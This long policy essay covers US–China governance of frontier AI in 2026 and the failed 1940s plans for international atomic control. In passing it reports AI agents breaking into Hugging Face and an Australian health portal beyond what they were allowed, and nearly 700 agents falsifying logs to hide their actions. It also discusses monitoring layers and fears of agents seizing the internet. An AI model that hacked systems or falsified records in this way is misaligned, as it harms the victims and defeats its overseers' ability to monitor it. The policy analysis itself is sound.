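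Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese essay on AI and the world order, describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the driving force behind the 5 per cent stake that OpenAI has discussed. In Zhou's account, Bessent got leading companies to discuss putting about 5 per cent of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government, whereas accounts in the American press start with Sam Altman's proposal. Zhou presents the stake as part of a turn from laissez-faire to state control, but also sees a deep conflict inside the US government, which uses the companies' models in war while labelling one of the companies a supply-chain risk. This describes 2026 fairly, and more carefully than the view that the companies simply obey.

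President Trump encouraged the simpler view in September, when he wrote that his administration had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". TechRadar objected in *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'* that no federal AI regulation existed, but a foreign government would be unwise to assume that he was wrong about his power.

Americans make the same inference about China. In his September essay on slowing AI development, Dario Amodei referred to "CCP-associated projects" that would pull ahead if American companies held back too long, although DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that Americans tend to mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the whole industry. State control makes all of these mistakes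 more likely. For example, Washington can mistake a plan to supply developers with public computing for computing that they already have.

These interpretations damage trust, but there is less evidence that they cause either government to tighten control over its AI companies. China began registering models in 2023, before the American measures that its analysts now cite, and its officials justify the planned law mainly by citing the risks of AI itself.

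### Able to deliver, able to hide

A government that can block a product launch and stop founders from travelling abroad can probably make its developers obey a treaty. That should make China's promises more believable than those of a government that has to argue with its companies in court. But the same government could order a developer to continue banned work in secret, and the developer could hardly refuse or tell anyone.

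In the earlier example of two countries considering restraint, suppose the rival puts the chance of a company breaking the limit at 10 per cent and the chance of a secret state programme at 20 per cent. The probability that restraint holds is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. If stronger control cuts the first risk to 5 per cent but makes the rival a little more suspicious, raising the second to 25 per cent, the probability becomes 0.95 × 0.75, or about 71 per cent, and the extra control has not helped. These numbers are invented, but once companies are fairly obedient, further obedience adds little, and the rival's doubts about the state matter more.

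Those doubts are harder to settle in China. In the United States, Anthropic published its objections to the June order within hours, and a shareholder's lawsuit made public the notes of Intel's talks with the Commerce Department. A comparable order to DeepSeek might never become public. That secrecy would also hurt China if it kept its word, because it would have trouble proving that it had told a company to stop.

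China's ability to deliver on an agreement also has limits. The October guidelines warned local officials against "swarm-like" rushes into new technology and threatened to hold them responsible for losses from blind investment. Such threats suggest that local governments do not always do as Beijing wishes, and a city that had paid for a data centre might help its owner evade a limit. Beijing can also reverse a decision suddenly, as it did in November 2020, when regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was to begin. Strong control is therefore most useful to a treaty partner that can see how China is using it, so inspection is more important with China than with a country that controls its developers less tightly.

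### A warning in the Party's journal

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), an essay on the global governance of AI, under the name Qing Yuan. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026) repeated the passage on the journal's website eleven days later.

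*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that it does not call for a slowdown. Some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

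The rest of the essay better indicates what Beijing might want from an agreement. Qing complains that countries' different standards for reporting software flaws delayed the response in 2026, when a single flaw in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries. Qing also blames repeated export controls by "individual countries" for destroying the trust needed to control military AI or assess risks jointly. Under Qing's proposal, each state would choose its own form of regulation. Cooperation would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and work through the United Nations and the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

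Incident notices would fit this programme well, and common tests might too, if each country ran them itself. A shared limit on training would be much harder to fit, especially if it left American export controls in place. Qing lists deepfakes and attacks on water and power systems before the loss of control, which matches the judgement in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart.

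Other evidence suggests that the warning was more than one journal's opinion. Xi had spoken of a "loss of control" in June, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reported that the authorities released a third version of their AI safety framework in September, with an updated classification of risks. Although Beijing dismissed the American calls for a slowdown that month, Zhuang and Sheehan's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) found that some influential people in Chinese AI policy were privately interested in the idea. Sheehan favours "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own sake, whatever the other does. This would need no trust, but it would not reassure either country that the other had slowed down.

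### Models that nobody can recall

Both governments have less control over a model once its developer publishes the weights. The US government could cut off access to Fable 5 in an evening because the weights had never left Anthropic's servers. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and DeepSeek and Zhipu have released those of V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. Neither the companies nor Beijing can recall copies that people have downloaded, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

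Zhou reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on one part of CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, and beat Mythos 5, which Washington had considered too dangerous for foreigners. One test does not show that the two models would be equally capable in a real attack, but a government gains little safety by restricting one model if a comparable one is free to download, and its companies may lose customers. The Cairo Review essay argues that discretionary American controls make Chinese open models more attractive abroad, since no official in Washington can switch them off. CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

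Governments keep some control over very large models because they can regulate the companies that rent out the hardware needed to run them. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so running the model takes a server full of specialised chips. This control doesn't extend to models small enough to run without such a server.

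Publishing a model can even help with verification. A common way to estimate the operations used in training is to multiply six by the number of parameters active at each step and by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so a hypothetical training set of 30 trillion tokens would have required about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Foreign experts can read the active parameter count from the published model, but they need the company's word or an inspection to learn the token count, and they can't use this method on models that a developer doesn't publish.

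An agreement on dangerous models would therefore have to require tests before publication, while the weights are still in one place. China's registration rules are poorly suited to this because they govern services offered to the Chinese public, and a company that uploads weights to a foreign website may not be offering such a service. A compute threshold would need a further rule for developers who add their own training to a published model, since they could stay below the limit while building on someone else's much larger training run.

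## Company pledges and US–China talks, July to December 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees who build frontier models asked for limits on their own work, and Anthropic's chief executive did the same in September and November. In between, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord. Trump also met Xi Jinping twice, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. By early December, the United States still had no federal law on frontier models and no AI treaty with China.

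### A request from inside the companies

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the frontier developers published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development means using AI models to do the research that produces better ones. The signers feared that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wanted to make a slowdown possible but did not ask for a pause. Their reason was that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

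Many of the signers were senior. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta's chief AI scientist. Their views differed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, and Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

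In Putnam's terms, frontier developers are among the domestic players who could wreck an international agreement, and many of their leading people were asking for one. But in the letter they asked only for tools, which place no burden on a company until someone uses them.

### Three steps, and a lead to protect

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave more specific reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement) and that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability.

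His first step was for every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its employees. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would have desks, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Banks already have resident supervisors who work in a similar way.

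Anthropic committed to this step immediately. In October it gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both companies but complains that neither gives evaluators the full access that "employee-like" implies, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman describe the same difficulty between states, and a developer would presumably show even less to inspectors from a rival country. Still, the evaluators could give governments some practical experience of inspecting an AI laboratory before they have to negotiate inspections.

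In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult without government support. Competition law, for example, generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A government could solve this by imposing the limits itself or by permitting the companies to agree on them.

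The third step is coordination with China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) summarises Amodei's condition that an agreement must either have strong verification or be so limited that a country could not gain a decisive military advantage by breaking it. He would begin with narrow agreements, such as testing powerful models before release and banning AI help with biological weapons. A global standards body might follow, and perhaps a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a broad limit on the rate of AI development would be much harder, because the reward for cheating would be enormous.

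Amodei also insists that the United States keep its lead, because he thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese developers allows. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger measures against smuggling, the theft of model weights and unauthorised distillation. He argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later.

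That may be true for the United States, which could then give up more time. China would negotiate from a weaker position and, as Fearon's model suggests, would have good reason to hold out for better terms, probably starting with an end to the chip controls.

### Objections from two governments and a peace institute

Trump rejected the idea within two days. On 14 September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and dismissed the claim that AI will take over the world as a hoax, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). By then Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had all agreed with Amodei about slowing down. The heads of the companies were asking for restraint and their government refused, which was the reverse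 of Putnam's involuntary defection.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded the same day that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). He objected to the description of China as a threat but did not reject slower development as such. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its article *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that Guo also called on all parties to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit.

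Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a policy institute, put the Chinese difficulty more precisely when she asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it while restricting China's access to computing power. Amodei's narrow agreements are a partial answer. A ban on helping anyone build biological weapons would protect China as much as the United States, whichever was ahead. A speed limit is much harder to defend on those grounds, because the leading country would benefit from both the added safety and keeping its lead.

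The Toda Peace Institute had published a different criticism in June, after an earlier essay in which Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate their rules and share chips among themselves. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues that such a group could not see what happens outside its borders, where many of the risks are, and would lack legitimacy with countries that had no part in writing its rules. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major advance in capability. Under Ryan's proposal, the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would help set the testing standards, and a body with broad membership would have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

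Ryan admits that verification might fail. Negotiations on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Ryan takes this as a reason to start early. In September, Amodei addressed part of the criticism by adding coordination with China as a separate step. Since China is the only country outside the coalition with several frontier developers, including it would achieve most of what Ryan wants on verification. It would do less for legitimacy, which will become more important as people everywhere run powerful models they have downloaded.

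Amodei's position at Anthropic also drew criticism. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. A limit that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. That is a good reason for a public authority to set the pace, as Amodei was asking.

### An accord without penalties

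On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence", which he prefers to "artificial intelligence". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

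The one-page text describes four layers of control, each of which checks the one before it:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the words quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).
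2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common test method, so each company can choose its own (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On the same day he promised never to stifle AI's growth. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI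 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Under the accord, a company's staff and auditor report problems to its board, and nobody has to tell the government. A week earlier, the same administration had agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law, but Congress was making little progress. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models through a procedure that needs every senator's consent, and Rand Paul objected (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Because one objection was enough to stop the bill, we can infer little from its failure about how many senators would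 have voted for it. On the day of the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the November elections. A Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

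The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when its signatories met the administration's AI task force. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for their controls by 31 December. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty.

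The companies may keep these promises anyway, with the June order against Anthropic in mind. But a foreign government can't rely on pressure that American officials apply at their own discretion.

### What Anthropic wants Congress to pass

In June, Anthropic had published a legislative proposal much closer to a licensing law, along with Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Ryan criticised. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained above a compute threshold in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three dangers. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the assessment led the government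 to conclude that the risk was unacceptable, it could block or reverse the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their weights and report safety incidents promptly.

The government could use this power only for the four named risks, and the law would have to include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Under such a law, officials worried about the jailbreak of Fable 5 would have needed an outside assessment of the model's cyber risk before blocking it. They could also have blocked it for Americans, which export law did not let them do. Much would depend on who decided what risk was acceptable. Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about that in June, and a third party's report would have given them better evidence but would not have settled the question.

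Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and powers to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a model that advances the frontier would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exemption for safety work. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

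Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and this plan could shrink that lead. If each wait delayed the next American model by a full 90 days and Chinese developers didn't slow down, three waits in a row would use up about nine months. The real loss would be smaller, because American developers could do other work while they waited and Chinese developers would have less to copy. But a government that cared about its lead would accept the speed limit more readily if China had a similar one, so it is a natural subject for negotiation.

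Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the plan would let the leading companies write the rules and keep others out. This is known as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. Le Pogam also thought the regulator would be a single point of failure, because Amodei discussed how to control AI but not how to control the officials with power over it. The second objection is unfair to the June proposal, which called for protections against abuse, although a power to block models is dangerous if misused. On the first objection, rules for frontier developers would spare a small company like Argil but raise costs for anyone trying to become a frontier developer. Legislators could reduce this problem by paying for the tests with public money or by choosing testers who don't depend on the large companies for business.

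Zvi, by contrast, worries that the rules will be too easy to satisfy, because developers could write risk reports that meet the letter of a law but reveal little. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept its own policy alongside it.

### What Trump and Xi put in writing

Xi visited Washington in late September, days before the accord. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the two governments agreed to continue talks on AI, which the Americans call the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for communicating about dangerous incidents. The White House committed to the channel in a fact sheet but left the details for later talks. Amodei cited the fact sheet with approval in November.

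Trump played down the summit's results within a week, telling reporters on 29 September, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought these modest results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He thought any cooperation was harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

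The two leaders met again in November in Shenzhen, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said they both saw a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA.

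Bessent's version would be a significant promise if both governments confirmed it. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that affirmation. "Military decisions" covers far more, from choosing a target to scheduling repairs. Being "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to pressing a button when a machine recommends it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice.

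The guardrails and the military promise require little of companies. A government can keep humans involved in its military decisions by ordering its armed forces to do so, but it needs information from its developers to use the incident channel.

### What an incident channel needs at home

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and each would probably need technical staff.

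No US federal law imposes a duty of this kind, but some state laws do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A first violation can cost a company up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

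These deadlines suit a regulator who wants to learn from accidents, but they are too long for a hotline. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese hospital's network, and the company notices at once. It could wait three days to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. State officials would then have to inform the federal government, which would have to decide what to tell China. By then the hospital would have discovered the attack itself, and the Chinese government might have concluded that it was deliberate. A company would need to report an attack still in progress directly to a federal office within hours.

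The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would provide part of this. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and submit to outside reviews, and would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules. It would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. In September the bill was still in committee, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Either approach would work for an incident channel, as long as companies reported to the federal government first.

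China may introduce a reporting duty sooner, through its planned AI safety rules. Disclosure to Chinese regulators would help the United States only if Beijing passed the information on.

The threshold for notifying the other country is hard to settle. Triolo suggests notification when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's rule would have required the United States to report the attack on Hugging Face, even though both companies were American. Chan's threshold would not have been met, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. An OpenAI agent also broke into a health data portal in Australia, which Triolo's rule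 would cover only if the agent used computers in the United States or China on the way.

A low threshold would produce many reports of minor break-ins and might reveal to a rival which systems are easy to attack. With a high threshold, the channel might go unused until an incident had become a crisis. The governments could use two levels, with routine notices between technical offices and an urgent line for attacks that are ongoing or affect critical systems. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. She distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, but a government receiving the first warning may not know which it is facing.

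Staff at the technical office would need to identify the model, establish whether the attack had stopped, and remove secrets from the report before sending it abroad. The nearly 700 agents that entered Hugging Face's systems tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs, so even their developer's records might be misleading. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models and could do this work, but it would need legal authority to demand records from a company during an incident.

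A duty on companies would also not cover the government's own models. If an intelligence agency's AI agent escaped, officials would have to choose between warning the rival and keeping the programme secret. A channel for reporting only companies' accidents would still be useful, but it would not reassure a government that mainly feared the other state's secret work.

### Whether Washington could promise more

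The results may have been limited partly because the US government could not have delivered on a stronger commitment. The export law behind the June order does not cover training inside the United States, so a president who promised China a limit on training would need either a new law or voluntary compliance from every developer.

But the US government had, or could probably have found, enough authority for most of the smaller commitments. Trump could have used the Defense Production Act to require incident reports, as President Biden had for safety tests, and relied on the existing test window and the threat of another export order for the rest. An American promise to report serious incidents within a day, or to test the largest models before release, would have been reasonably credible while Trump was in office, but binding the next president would have required legislation.

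The companies were unlikely to oppose such promises. The leaders of several had called for slower development, and Anthropic had asked Congress for a law letting the government block its products. The companies might have objected once they saw the details, as companies often do, but the administration never tested whether they would.

Officials' statements also suggest that a lack of legal authority was not what prevented a stronger agreement. Trump said he refused limits because the United States was leading and the dangers were a hoax. At the November summit he said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although he added that people had to be careful with the technology. David Sacks spoke of trust and verification when he argued against a slowdown. If the administration had wanted a stronger agreement and lacked only the legal power, it would have had good reason to support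 the FRONTIER Act, under which the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Instead, it negotiated the accord with the companies.

China's position supports the same reading. Beijing has more control over what its companies release than Washington does, but it did not offer to limit its developers at either meeting. Its public complaints were about American chip controls and talk of a Chinese threat.

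Legal authority could matter more after a serious accident. If Trump suddenly changed his mind, he could probably issue an order within days requiring companies to report incidents, but Congress would probably have to approve any limit on training.

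## The atomic monopoly and the failed plan for international control, 1943 to 1958

In 1946 Congress made the US government the sole owner of every American plant large enough to produce material for an atomic bomb. The same year, the government offered to hand such plants to an international authority if other countries accepted the same rules. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the American bomb, lost access to most of the work and tested its own bomb in 1952. No private developer could have stopped either the US or the Soviet government from keeping a promise.

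### Secret promises to Britain

Britain was the first country to start a serious atomic bomb programme. It could not spare the resources in wartime, so it paused the work and sent its experts to the American Manhattan Project as junior partners (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. Their scientists were to share research fully, but they would share information about the design and operation of large plants only case by case. Because the United States was paying most of the cost, Churchill let the president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

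A year later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments chose to end it. In the same memorandum, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to negotiate its control. They also called for enquiries into the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had urged both of them to open talks with the Soviet Union.

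In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation", but they soon disagreed about what it meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how Britain asked for help with reactors to make plutonium, one of the two materials used in bombs. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

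American officials had other objections to helping Britain. They thought reactors there would be too exposed in a war. They also said that a revised agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, where it might disrupt the talks on international control.

### Why the consultants wanted to own the plants

The American plan for those talks began with five consultants to the State Department, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report after Acheson, the official who oversaw it, and Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

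The consultants first considered having countries promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check. Checking would be hard because most of the steps towards a bomb are also steps towards nuclear power. An inspector who found a reactor would still have to work out what its owner meant to do with the plutonium. They cited an estimate that a single plant for separating uranium-235, the other bomb material, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such a job, and an agency that did no research of its own would not recognise new methods of making bombs. Each country would also have a reason to start a secret programme in case the others had one.

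They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any country that opened its own mine would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would only have to find the mine, not prove what the ore was for. This was possible because uranium is the only material found in nature that can sustain a chain reaction.

Governments and companies could keep the safer activities, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine. The consultants also counted some power reactors as safe if they used "denatured" fuel, which they believed would be very hard to turn into a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such denaturing is not technically possible, so the consultants were wrong to count these reactors as safe.

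The Authority would have no army to defend its plants, so it would spread them among countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs. The United States would keep its advantage until that balance existed. It could go on making bombs for a period still to be negotiated, and the consultants assured Washington that it would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway. They published this reassurance, and a Soviet reader could reasonably have taken it as a reason to refuse the plan.

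### Two plans that each put the other side first

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new 12-member UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council lose their veto over it. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto strategically almost worthless here, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. Demanding its removal therefore gained Baruch very little and gave Moscow an easy objection.

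The order of the steps mattered more. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its deposits while the United States still had its bombs and plants. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could quit early having given up little. They list the survey among Baruch's changes, but the consultants had already made raw materials the Authority's first job.

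Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, in which governments would ban atomic weapons first and consider controls afterwards. This would have let the Soviet Union stop halfway too, after the American bombs were gone but before anyone had inspected its own programme.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
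| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
| American bombs | The US gives them up at a stage to be negotiated | The US gives them up once controls work | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violations | No stated penalties | Fixed penalties, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own law; the veto stays |

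According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any willingness to change its position over the next six months. Documents from Stalin's papers, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that the Soviet position shifted slightly. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his government seemed to oppose verification altogether. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov then proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. This was a limited concession, because the Soviet Union would presumably have kept its veto there.

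The commission voted on 30 December 1946, according to a New York Herald Tribune report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Ten members supported a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could veto, and it went no further.

Both sides said they wanted to abolish atomic weapons, but they could not agree on who would go first or how to check compliance. Such disagreement is to be expected when the obstacles are secrecy and the terms of a deal. Both governments controlled their atomic programmes as fully as a state can, but this did not help them agree.

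### The law that cut off the allies

The Senate had passed a bill on atomic energy shortly before Baruch's speech, and Truman signed it in August. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, separate from the UN body of almost the same name. The American commission took ownership of all fissionable material in the country (plutonium, enriched uranium and similar materials), and the government would compensate anyone who already owned such material. Private contractors could operate the commission's plants but not own them.

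All information about making bombs, producing fissionable material or using it for power became "restricted data" unless the commission decided it was safe to publish. Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. McMahon's first draft had been much more liberal, but conservatives in Congress toughened it in early 1946, just after news of a Soviet spy ring broke.

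The Act also banned the exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy, with no exception for Britain or Canada. The ban would last until Congress declared that effective international safeguards against atomic weapons existed. Such safeguards were unlikely without Soviet agreement, so in practice Britain's access to the information now depended on the Soviet Union.

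Any later international agreement that Congress approved would override the Act wherever the two conflicted, so the national monopoly did not legally prevent an international one. But this provision did not protect the Quebec and Hyde Park promises, which were older and which Congress had never approved. The Senate had not seen the Quebec Agreement. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if the Senate had seen the agreement, though he may have been trying to please his guest. A secret promise by one president gave Britain little protection against a new Congress that did not know about it.

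### Britain's own bomb

On 8 January 1947, nine days after voting for the American plan at the UN, the British government decided to build an atomic bomb. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers made the decision in secret, and Parliament heard only an indirect reference to it in May 1948. *What's the Context?* (Bennett, 2022), a British government history, quotes foreign secretary Ernest Bevin's demand for a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

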